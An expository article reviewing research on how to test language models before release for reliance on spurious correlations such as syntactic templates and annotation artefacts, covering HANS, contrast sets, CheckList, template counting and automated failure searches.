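# Testing a language model for reliance on incorrect correlations before release: design and limits

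## What it means for a model to rely on an incorrect correlation

A language model relies on an incorrect correlation when it bases its answer on a feature of the question that accompanied that answer in training but is not a reason for it. In an example from *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), by Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, a model will answer "France" to "Where is Paris located?" but may also answer "France" to the meaningless "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which casts doubt on how it arrived at the first answer. To catch the problem before release, a developer needs questions like the second, for which reading the question and recognising its pattern lead to different results.

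The two questions have different semantics (what a sentence means) but the same syntax (how its words fit together grammatically). Part-of-speech tags, which label each word's grammatical role, show the shared syntax. "Where" and "quickly" are adverbs, "is" and "sit" are verbs, "Paris" is a proper noun in both, and "located" and "clouded" are past participles, so both questions have the tags adverb, verb, proper noun, participle. Syntax and semantics are never entirely separate, as Shaib and colleagues acknowledge. "Where" and "quickly" are both adverbs, but only "where" indicates that the question is about a place.

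A syntactic template is a sequence of part-of-speech tags that recurs often in a body of text. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for sequences of four to eight tags that repeat at least a set number of times. One of their templates fits both "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class", which share almost no words. They found that 76% of the templates in model-written text were also among the common tag sequences in the training data, compared with 35% of the templates in human-written text. Models evidently learn templates from their training data and reuse them, which is harmless in itself.

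The problem arises when a template is correlated with a domain, which is the subject area or task that a question belongs to, such as geography or sentiment labelling. A template *t* and a domain *d* are correlated when P(*t* | *d*), the template's frequency within the domain, is well above P(*t*), its frequency in the data as a whole. By Bayes' rule, P(*t* | *d*) / P(*t*) equals P(*d* | *t*) / P(*d*). If a template is five times as common in geography as in the data as a whole, a question that uses it is therefore five times as likely to be about geography as a question drawn from all the data. Such a correlation is spurious because the word order does not make "France" the right answer. A model that uses a spurious correlation to produce its answer is taking a shortcut.

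A single reply of "France" to a nonsense prompt does not prove that the model relies on this kind of shortcut. The model may have memorised that Paris and France go together, in which case it would give the same reply to any sentence containing "Paris".

### Why held-out questions miss a shortcut

Developers usually check a trained model with held-out testing. They set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest and then measure accuracy on the unseen part. This can detect a model that has memorised its training questions, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because a random split puts the same correlation into both parts.

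Suppose a dataset has 10,000 questions with the same tags as "Where is Paris located?", and 95% of them ask for a country. The other 5% are exceptions such as "When was Paris founded?", which has the same tags but needs a date. A developer trains on 8,000 of these questions and holds out 2,000, about 100 of which will be exceptions. One model uses only the tags, and whenever they match, it names the country of the place mentioned. A second model uses the whole question and gets 5% of its answers wrong, whatever the question asks for.

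| Model | Right on 1,900 country questions | Right on 100 exceptions | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the template alone | 1,900 | 0 | 95% |
| Reads the question | 1,805 | 95 | 95% |

The totals are identical, so only the column of exceptions distinguishes the models, and an evaluator can draw up that column only if they already suspect the template. The signal is even weaker in a realistic test set. If questions with this template make up a tenth of the set, failing every exception lowers the total score by half a percentage point.

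In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) created the same situation with images. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task, because the shapes can be classified by outline, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. All three rules pass a held-out test that places the shapes in the same corners. The network had learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved to other corners.

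The same thing happens by accident in real datasets. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) trained a classifier to detect fake news in Urdu. The fake articles in the training collection averaged 117 words and the real ones 35. On held-out articles from that collection, the classifier scored 0.929 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. On a second collection, where both fake and real articles were about 160 or 170 words long, it labelled 13,350 of 13,388 articles fake, although half were real. The collections also differ in subject matter, so length may not be the only cause, but a rule that long articles are fake would produce this result.

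### Artefacts, baselines and HANS

Much of what researchers know about shortcuts in language comes from a task called natural language inference. A system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). To collect training data in bulk for the SNLI dataset, Stanford researchers showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label.

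The workers fell into routines when writing sentences. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) gives the example of a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men. For entailment, the worker made the number vague ("at least three people"). For neutral, the worker added a purpose (she is providing for her family), and for contradiction, a "not". Annotation artefacts are patterns like these that the writing process leaves in the data. Some may come from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence for a sample caption about two dogs in a field. "Animal" and "outdoors" were both among the five words most indicative of entailment in the finished dataset.

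A simple test for artefacts is the hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier trained and tested with every premise deleted. Nobody can do the task as intended without the premise, so any accuracy above that of always guessing the most common label must come from clues in the hypotheses or from general knowledge. Gururangan and colleagues reached 67% on SNLI this way, where guessing gives 34%, and about 53% on its more varied successor, MultiNLI (MNLI). Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried ten datasets and did better than guessing on six. On the other four, their classifier did no better than repeating the most common label, so the defect is in particular datasets rather than in the task. Newer classifiers show the defect too. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals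 and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, got 61.6% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 89.4% from both sentences, and counted 1,784 uses of "nobody is", all labelled contradiction.

Giveaway words are easy to count, but McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied cues closer to sentence structure. They suspected that models trained on MNLI had learned three rules of thumb, each predicting entailment whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise in a certain way. To test this, they wrote HANS, a test set designed to make those rules fail.

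| Rule of thumb | Predicts entailment when | Pair on which it fails | MNLI pairs for / against the rule | BERT's accuracy where the rule works / fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | all words of the hypothesis occur in the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 / 261 | 95% / 16% |
| Subsequence | the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 1,274 / 72 | 99% / 4% |
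| Constituent | the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 1,004 / 58 | 98% / 16% |

The suspicion arises because the rule holds in about 95% of the subsequence and constituent cases in the MNLI training data, the same proportion as in the worked example about countries.

For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence patterns on which it gives the right label and five on which it gives the wrong one. They filled each pattern with 1,000 sets of words, which produced 30,000 sentence pairs in all. They chose nouns that could plausibly swap places, so that no model could reject a hypothesis just for being odd. Where a pattern depended on the grammar of a particular verb, they used only verbs that appeared in MNLI at least 50 times in the relevant constructions. The only labels are entailment and non-entailment,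 so guessing would score 50%. BERT, then among the strongest language models, scored 84% on MNLI's test set but between 4% and 16% on the HANS pairs where the rules give the wrong label. Three models of other designs scored at most 11% on those pairs.

Scores so far below chance are more informative than scores near it, because a model that found the sentences confusing would score around 50%, whereas these models gave the same wrong label almost every time. People found HANS hard too (crowd workers averaged 76%, trained linguists 97%), but the crowd workers' errors fell about equally on both labels. HANS results alone don't establish that a model follows word overlap, however. Every HANS pair has complete overlap, so a model that follows overlap gives the same answers as one that answers "entailment" to any unfamiliar sentence. McCoy and colleagues accordingly call the results consistent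 with the rules of thumb. They also showed that the design of the models was not the main obstacle, since BERT got everything right after training on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs built like those in HANS.

HANS also gave the most direct demonstration that held-out accuracy does not reveal whether a model relies on shortcuts. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final layer. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object ("The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor"), their scores ranged from 0% to 66%. A developer choosing among the copies by held-out accuracy could not have told which ones would fail on the swapped pairs.

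The failure still appears in models trained the old way. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that an ordinarily trained BERT has 84.6% accuracy on MNLI but 9.5% on examples where lexical overlap suggests the wrong label. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that baseline models trained on natural language inference data classified 94.7% of HANS pairs as entailment, although only half of them are.

Developers no longer train a model for one task at a time. They train it on an enormous body of web text, then on instructions for many tasks together, and testers put the question to it directly. There is then no single dataset to split in two, and where the training data are secret, a tester cannot count the correlations in them. The model may also have seen the test items during training, so memorisation could explain any surprising success. The older cues still have some effect, however. *Shortcuts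 or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) found traces of them in eight large language models, even on newly written items.

### Correlation, use and harm

People make three separate claims about a correlation: the data contain it, a model uses it, and its use causes errors after release. They often offer evidence for one claim as if it settled the others.

Counting words or running a hypothesis-only baseline can show that the data contain a correlation, but not whether a model that sees the whole input will rely on it. Gururangan and colleagues tried to test this by splitting the SNLI test set into pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and pairs that it got wrong. The best of three models given both premise and hypothesis scored 93% on the first group and 73% on the second, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The drop fits that conclusion,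 but pairs whose hypothesis doesn't reveal the label may also be harder for other reasons.

To show that a model relies on a suspect feature, a tester has to change what the right answer depends on, leave the feature alone, and see whether the model's answer changes. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) ran this test on 600 examples that a model without the context, or one that saw only short runs of words, had labelled correctly. They kept the sentence containing the suspect feature and rewrote its context so that a different label became correct. A model relying on the feature would have repeated the old label and been wrong. RoBERTa, which saw the full input, got between 75% and 90% right on seven of the eight kinds of edit, but only 42% where the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment.

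BERT followed the overlap rule nearly all the time, while RoBERTa mostly overrode it, even though the correlation was plainly present in its training data. A correlation's presence in the training data is therefore a poor guide to whether a model uses it, and a tester has to check each model and each correlation. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), a later and broader study, similarly found that reliance on part of the input varies with the task and the data.

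Whether a model's use of an incorrect correlation leads to errors after release depends on what people ask it. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. It worked on scans from those hospitals but performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. There is less evidence on this point for language models. Zewe, in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, forecasts that work with customer enquiries, clinical notes and financial reports could suffer, but does not record actual failures.

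In the worked example, a record would have to include how many of the questions users ask with that template are exceptions. If 5% are, a model that relies on the template will get 5% of those questions wrong, as it did in testing. On a history website, where most visitors want to know when a town was founded, the same model will be wrong most of the time.

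## Choosing which correlation to test

A test for a shortcut starts with the claim that changing one feature of the input should not change the right answer. For "Where is Paris located?", the claim would be that the answer does not depend on the order of adverbs, verbs and nouns in the question. The tester also has to justify the claim, because a model needs most of the correlations it learns.

Researchers call correlations spurious for several reasons. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveyed 287 papers. In 44% of them the reason was that the correlation fails on new data, in 36% that it is irrelevant to the task, in 28% that it does social harm, and in 18% that a person would not use it. Some papers gave more than one reason. Only 4% used the statistical definition, a correlation without a causal link.

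One of these complaints can be true of a correlation when another is not. No doctor would diagnose pneumonia from the metal token on an X-ray, but the token predicts the disease well as long as the scans come from the same hospitals. A tester who objects that a correlation will fail on new data therefore has to say which new data, and Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely do.

### The dispute over what makes a correlation incorrect

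Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) give the strictest answer in *Competency Problems*. They hold that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single simple feature and the label is spurious. For any word *x*, P(*y* | *x*) should be the same for every label *y*. Even "amazing" should not predict that a film review is positive, because a competent reader knows that the word can follow "not" or be sarcastic. They grant that a developer who only wants accurate labels would benefit from exploiting "amazing", but they want to test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

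*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) uses a different definition, counting a correlation as an artefact only if it would be missing from an ideal sample of the task. By that definition, the correlation between "amazing" and positive reviews is not an artefact, because real reviewers use the word as praise.

Gardner and colleagues' rule has the advantage that a program can apply it. For a word that occurs *n* times, with a share *p* of those occurrences under one label, they compute

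z = (*p* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*),

where *p*₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information. SNLI has three labels, so *p*₀ is 1/3. If 40% of a word's occurrences are in entailment pairs, z is 1.4 after 100 occurrences and 14 after 10,000. With a correction for testing 28,000 different words, the bar is about 5. The same slight preference therefore passes in a small dataset and fails in a large one. In SNLI the words with the highest scores for the neutral label were "for" and "to". A rule that flags words this ordinary gives a tester far more candidates than anyone could test.

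Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objected that the rule also treats different kinds of correlation the same way. Suppose the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise. In "The pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. Another group of reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but would be unlikely to use "amazing" as a criticism. The correlation between "pizza" and praise is therefore the one likely to fail on new data.

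A word can also affect the correct label without predicting it by itself. If "was great", "wasn't great", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" are equally common, then neither "great" nor "wasn't" makes praise more likely, yet changing either one reverses the verdict. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task and can't be done from frequencies alone.

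Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, add that removing every correlation between a single word and a label would not stop a model from learning shortcuts. In their example, a model trains on "very good" and "not bad" as positive and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word appears equally often with both labels, but the model can memorise the pairs, and it will then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words leaves the same problem with longer combinations, and balancing every combination leaves the model nothing to learn.

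### Counterfactual invariance

Eisenstein's swap of "pizza" for "movie" informally checks counterfactual invariance, which Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) define in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let *Z* be a property that should not affect the prediction, and let *X*(*z*) be the text as it would have been if *Z* had the value *z* and everything else had stayed the same. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if *f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for all values *z* and *z*′. For example, a sentiment classifier should assign the same sentiment to "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food". In a test of sentence patterns, *Z* is the template, and the two texts might be "Where is Paris located?" and "Can you tell me where to find Paris?".

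The definition is about individual texts, so comparing averages cannot show whether a model meets it. Eisenstein notes that the sentiment of a film review should be invariant to the actors but need not be independent of them. If good actors tend to make good films, a classifier that ignores their names will still rate reviews of their films higher on average. A tester therefore needs pairs of texts that differ only in *Z*, which ordinary datasets seldom contain.

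The definition also does not specify which *Z* to test. Veitch and colleagues describe a model whose predicted star rating changes when "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, is replaced with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor. They say it is up to each analyst to judge, for each use, whether film genre is a fair clue to the rating.

### Surface features that are legitimate evidence

Take the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". "Not" is one of the best-known giveaway words for contradiction, but here it is also legitimate evidence, since nobody could label the pair correctly without noticing it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, use this example to distinguish two probabilities:

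- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label changes if the feature is replaced.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label produces the label in question.

A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency, so a model should use it, but only together with the rest of the sentence.

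The kind of test to write depends on this distinction. For a director's name, the tester changes the name and expects the same answer, which *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls an invariance test. For "not", that test would penalise a model for correctly changing its answer, so the tester has to keep the word and change something else so that the correct label changes.

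When testers change examples to test for a correlation, they can also make the examples harder in other ways. Joshi and colleagues measured reliance on word overlap using sentence pairs with high overlap whose label is not entailment. RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on pairs from HANS but 93.6% on pairs from MNLI itself. The HANS pairs also require an understanding of passives and of adverbs such as "probably", which are rare in MNLI. Judged by the HANS score alone, the model would seem much more dependent on overlap than the MNLI score suggests.

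A syntactic template, like a director's name and unlike the word "not", usually doesn't affect the correct answer. For example, "France" is still the correct answer when the question about Paris is rephrased, and it doesn't become the correct answer to a different question that uses the same template. Syntax does matter when word order carries the meaning, as in "The doctor paid the actor", where it shows who paid whom.

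Letting a model use the template can also be reasonable when it has little else to go on. If a user's question is garbled, its sentence pattern may be the best remaining clue to what they want. Schwartz and Stanovsky defend fallbacks of this kind, arguing that a reader asked who the US president is, with no date given, should assume the question is about the present. They also suggest that a model could ask the user instead. The safer claim to test is therefore that a template should not override clear wording.

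### Counting templates

A developer who has the training data can find candidates by counting. A tagging program labels every word in every prompt, and a script collects the most frequent tag sequences. Shaib and colleagues kept the top 100 in their study of generated text. For each template *t* and domain *d*, the developer then compares P(*t* | *d*) with P(*t*). Here is an invented example with 3,000 prompts:

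| Prompts | Total | With the template | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 600 | 540 | 0.90 |
| All other domains | 2,400 | 60 | 0.025 |
| Whole dataset | 3,000 | 600 | 0.20 |

P(*t* | *d*) is 0.90 and P(*t*) is 0.20, so the template is 4.5 times as common in geography as in the data as a whole. Shaib and colleagues require only that P(*t* | *d*) be "significantly larger" than P(*t*), so the tester must choose the cut-off. Their benchmark for sentence patterns uses the model's own accuracy as a stand-in for these frequencies, since the exact composition of the training data may be unavailable.

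Because P(*t*) includes the geography prompts, the ratio cannot exceed 1/P(*d*), which is 5 here, so it can understate a strong correlation. If geography made up half the data, even a template that occurred nowhere else would only reach 2. Dividing the template's frequency in geography by its frequency in the other domains avoids this ceiling and gives 0.90/0.025, or 36. The ratio can also overstate the correlation for rare templates. A template that occurs five times in the whole dataset, four of them in geography, has a ratio of 4, but among thousands of tag sequences some will reach that ratio by chance.

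The 60 prompts from other domains are also worth reading because they are the only evidence in the data against the rule that prompts with this template are about geography. With so few exceptions, training does little to replace that rule with a more accurate one.

### Letting a model propose the patterns

Template counting finds only sequences of tags. *UNMASK* (2026) covers more kinds of pattern by having a language model propose them. The model read batches of examples from a sample of 5,000 MNLI pairs, without their labels, and suggested surface patterns that recur but have no logical bearing on the task. For each pattern, it also wrote a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. For example, one line returns true if the premise and hypothesis share more than two words.

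The model generated 625 patterns. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. A statistical filter then kept only patterns associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. The ten highest-scoring patterns advanced to the next stage.

The next step tested whether a trained classifier used these patterns. GPT-4o rewrote pairs so that the check returned false while the correct label stayed the same, and Qwen3-32B judged whether the label was still correct. An audit of 100 accepted rewrites found that it was in 94. A pattern counted as used if removing it lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label by a clear and statistically significant amount. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Five of the ten are shown here with their odds ratios, which measure how many times greater the odds of the label are when the pattern is present.

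| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average fall in probability, in points | Used by BERT / RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | Yes / yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | Yes / yes |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | Yes / yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise; "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | Yes / no |
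| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise; "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | No / no |

The pattern with the strongest correlation in the data is the one that neither classifier was shown to use. *UNMASK* takes this as evidence that a strong correlation need not affect a model, which is true in general but doubtful here. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, more than removing the pattern above it, which passed the test on BERT. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradiction pairs, so the test more likely had too few examples to reach significance. A tester should not conclude that a model ignores a pattern because a test failed to confirm that the model uses it.

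Verification also cannot show that using a pattern is wrong. *UNMASK* confirmed all ten of its patterns on a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. Several were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, and treating these as signs of abuse is plainly wrong. But the largest effect, a fall of 67 points for BERT, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are a good reason to call a comment toxic.

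On film reviews, the procedure tested 13 patterns, all lists of words like "excellent" or "terrible", and confirmed none. *UNMASK* explains this result by saying that the task measures sentiment words. But the test may also be too weak to detect reliance on them. The rewritten review has to stay as positive as before, so it will still contain other praise, and a classifier that only counts positive words would pass as easily as one that uses the review's meaning.

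### Setting two features against each other

When a tester has a long list of candidate correlations, it helps to know which features a model picks up most readily when its training data fit more than one rule. Suppose a classifier has to tell code from prose, but all the code it trains on is in Spanish and all the prose is in English. Sorting by language and sorting by content both give the right label for every training example. To find out which rule the classifier learned, the tester can show it Spanish prose and English code, where the two rules disagree. In an experiment of this kind with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the classifier had learned to sort by language.

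The researchers ran 1,326 of these contests among 37 features and gave each feature a "feature strength", a number like a chess rating. The difference between two features' strengths predicts which one the classifier will follow, and how firmly. For pairs left out of the calculation, these predictions identified the right winner 92% of the time. Language was among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were among the weakest. For a classifier meant to detect lying, almost any conspicuous feature that accompanies the lies in its training data is therefore worth testing.

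The strengths are only a rough guide. They depend on the training method, and a fine-tuned model's strengths were only weakly related to those of a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. Which feature the model followed sometimes depended on how the features were paired. A model trained to tell confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones followed mood, but it followed confidence when trained to tell confident, sad texts from hedged, happy ones. The paired features also coincided perfectly in these experiments, whereas real data usually contain exceptions like the 60 prompts above. The results are preliminary, since AI agents ran most of the experiments and the researchers did not review the code in detail.

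### When the training data are secret

Outside testers usually cannot compute P(*t* | *d*) for a commercial model, but they can count templates in its output. Shaib and colleagues found that models largely reuse templates from their training data, so a template that a closed model overuses was probably common in its training data too. But the output does not show which domain the template came from, which testers need to know because the correlation is between template and domain.

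Another option is to borrow templates from a public dataset that the model may have been trained on. Shaib and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick this way, but called their results speculative because they could not confirm that either model had been trained on the dataset.

A tester can also search for failures directly and leave the cause for later. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, built a tool called SURF that needs only the ability to send prompts and read replies. The tester describes a kind of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right. SURF then works in rounds:

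1. It draws up to five attributes from a long list, such as "the query is in Russian", and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. A round typically produces 360 prompts.
2. The model under test replies, and another model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails.
3. Attributes that appear in the worst failures become more likely to be drawn in the next round.

Searches like this found odd behaviour in every model tested. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The search for unwarranted contradictions returned 75 prompts for each model, and 52% of them produced one from Haiku 4.5, compared with 9% from Claude Opus 4.5. These percentages don't measure error rates in ordinary use, because the search keeps the prompts that are best at triggering the behaviour. In most of the searches, reworded versions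 of the prompts still caused failures tens of per cent of the time, so the failures were not one-off accidents.

Without the training data, a tester can't explain the failure. Haiku can clearly do the sum, so something about the prompt triggers the denial, but the reply doesn't show whether the trigger is the opening "Is", the equals sign or something else. Murray and colleagues have a second tool that traces failures back to training examples, and they demonstrated it on Tülu 3, a model whose training data are public.

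### Correlations that nobody listed

SURF finds only failures that someone has described, and it searches only with the attributes on its list, which Murray and colleagues took from a single public dataset. Counting tags will not reveal a correlation with a topic or a writing style, and *UNMASK* misses those too, because nobody can write them as a simple true-or-false check. Testing two features against each other does not show whether the model relies on a third.

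A search that finds nothing is therefore hard to interpret. *UNMASK* also searched RewardBench2, a set of model answers with human preferences, and in one part of it, none of the 95 proposed patterns passed the statistical filter. Either that part has no surface patterns that predict the preferred answer, or it has some that the checks could not express. *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (2023) similarly warns that a simple classifier used as a detector will find only the dominant spurious features, while a model like BERT can learn thousands. A tester can always add correlations to the list, but a model that relies on one nobody thought of will still pass.

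## Writing questions that separate wording from meaning

After choosing a template, a tester writes questions for which following the template gives a different answer from reading the words. Shaib and colleagues write each question in five versions. The exact version keeps the wording used in training. The synonym version replaces words with others that have the same meaning, the antonym version replaces them with opposites, and the disfluent version replaces them with random words that have the same part-of-speech tags. The paraphrase keeps the meaning but uses a different template.

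| Version | Example | Template | Meaning | Careful reader's answer | What a different answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Kept | Kept | France | The model does not know the fact or cannot do the task |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Kept | Kept | France | The model needs the exact words it saw in training |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | Kept | Broken | None | "France" suggests use of the template, a memorised pair or a guess at what the user meant |
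| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | Kept | Broken | None | As for the antonym version |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | Changed | Kept | France | The model needs the familiar template |

The versions are informative only when compared with each other. A model that relies on the template should keep answering "France" when the words stop making sense, and should do worse on the paraphrase. A model that has memorised the pair will answer "France" to all five.

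### Minimal pairs, contrast sets and CheckList

Linguists used controlled changes of this kind long before anyone tested a language model. A minimal pair is two words that differ in one sound and in meaning. For example, "pat" and "bat" show that the difference between the sounds "p" and "b" matters in English. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, cite a 1946 work for the term "minimal pair".

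Researchers later applied the idea to whole sentences, testing whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair. A model can pass such a test for the wrong reason if the grammatical sentence is shorter or uses more common words. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) therefore uses sets of four sentences. In "The cat sleeps", "The cats sleep", "The cat sleep" and "The cats sleeps", every word occurs equally often in the correct and incorrect sentences, so a model can't separate the two groups by word frequency alone.

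Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets extend the minimal pair to existing test questions. An expert makes small edits to a question, each producing a new question that usually has a different answer. In one example, an astronaut's career followed a normal course "once she was picked". Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of events but leaves almost all the wording the same. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it answers every question in it correctly.

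On DROP, a test of reading comprehension with numbers, the model's score fell from 79.9 on the original questions to 54.2 on the edited ones, and it was consistent on only 39% of the sets. To check whether the edited questions were simply harder, the researchers answered samples from four other datasets themselves, each working only on questions someone else had written. Their scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points on the edited questions, while the models' scores fell by between 4.6 and 15.2. Difficulty therefore explains some of the drop on some datasets, but not most of it. Gardner and colleagues also warn that a contrast set can reveal a fault but can't prove that a model has none, because nobody can write every possible edit.

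An edited question in a contrast set has its own right answer. For example, "How is Paris governed?" has the same tags as "Where is Paris located?", but "France" is plainly a wrong answer to it. Questions like this are a useful addition to the five versions because with the antonym version, "Where is Paris undefined?", the tester has to decide what a good reply would be.

CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) presented in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted two kinds of test from software engineering:

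- An invariance test changes something that should not matter and expects the same output. When the researchers swapped place names in tweets to airlines, Google's commercial sentiment model failed 20.8% of the time.
- A directional expectation test changes something that should matter and states which way the output should move. When they added insults such as "You are lame", the same model rated 34.6% of the tweets as noticeably more positive.

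CheckList also lets a tester write one sentence with gaps and fill the gaps from word lists, which quickly produces hundreds of items. In a trial, practitioners who used it wrote about twice as many tests as those who did not, and found almost three times as many faults.

The synonym and paraphrase versions of the Paris question are invariance tests. The antonym version is a directional test, because the answer should no longer be "France". The disfluent version fits neither category well, because a careful reader would find no meaning in it.

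### From template to finished question

Before writing any questions, the tester has to decide how finely to divide the parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" have the same template only if the tags are broad. Shaib and colleagues list finer tags, taken from the tagging program spaCy, which separate question adverbs such as "where" from ordinary ones such as "quickly", and "is" from "sit".

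"How sits Paris clouded?" would match at the finer level too. But English has only a few question adverbs, so every disfluent version would have to begin with one and would keep a little of the original meaning. Either level is defensible, but a tester who switches between them can't say what the test held constant.

The next step is to replace the words. Many replacements are wrong because a word can have several senses. A dictionary of synonyms offers both "commend" and "urge" for "recommend", but only "commend" fits in "I highly recommend it". In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined a program that swapped words in news articles to fool a classifier. Of its 26,600 swaps, about 20% used a synonym for the word's sense in the sentence, and 75% used a synonym for a different sense.

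Faulty swaps like these can make a model look much worse than it is. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) found in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that 38% of the changes made by two such programs introduced grammatical errors. When they tightened the programs' rules to match people's judgements of meaning and grammar, the rate at which the programs fooled the classifiers fell by more than 70 percentage points.

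After the substitution, the tester runs the tagger again to confirm that the template is unchanged. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) checked synonym swaps automatically by matching tags, but found that strict matching often gave wrong results and made the filter agree less well with human ratings. They wanted natural rewordings, and matching tags were only a rough sign of those. A template test requires the tags themselves to stay the same, so the tester should drop a mismatched item even if the synonym is good. For example, "Where is Paris undefined?" might fail this check, because dictionaries list "undefined" as an adjective and "located" is a participle.

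Automatic checkers can also fail on odd sentences. Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 grammatical texts, and a widely used grammar checker reported only 0.97 errors per text on average. A person should therefore check the tags of disfluent items.

People also have to check the meaning, because the usual automatic measure fails to detect the most important changes, those that reverse it. Programs often compare two sentences by converting each to a list of numbers and measuring how similar the lists are. Chiang and Lee found that replacing words with antonyms lowered this similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms did.

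*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) provides a good model for the raters' instructions. Raters judge separately whether both sentences make the same claim and whether the new one sounds natural. They ignore differences in style and word order, but reject a new sentence that flips a negation, changes a number, name or tense, reverses a comparison, or swaps subject and object. A tester can use the same list for antonym items, which must contain at least one of these changes and no second change that cancels it.

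Raters need to see the whole item, because a reworded option can keep its meaning but no longer fit the question. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), one question asks which two terms describe weather, and one answer option is "wind direction and amount of erosion". A model reworded the option as "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The content is the same, but both raters pointed out that the option no longer consists of two terms.

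Even careful raters disagree, especially about synonyms. Chataigner and colleagues had people judge 4,452 rewordings by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.76 and 0.92 for the two models' preposition changes, but only 0.23 and 0.16 for their synonyms. Most disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural. A tester therefore needs at least two raters per item and a third to settle disputes, and needs to publish the level of agreement.

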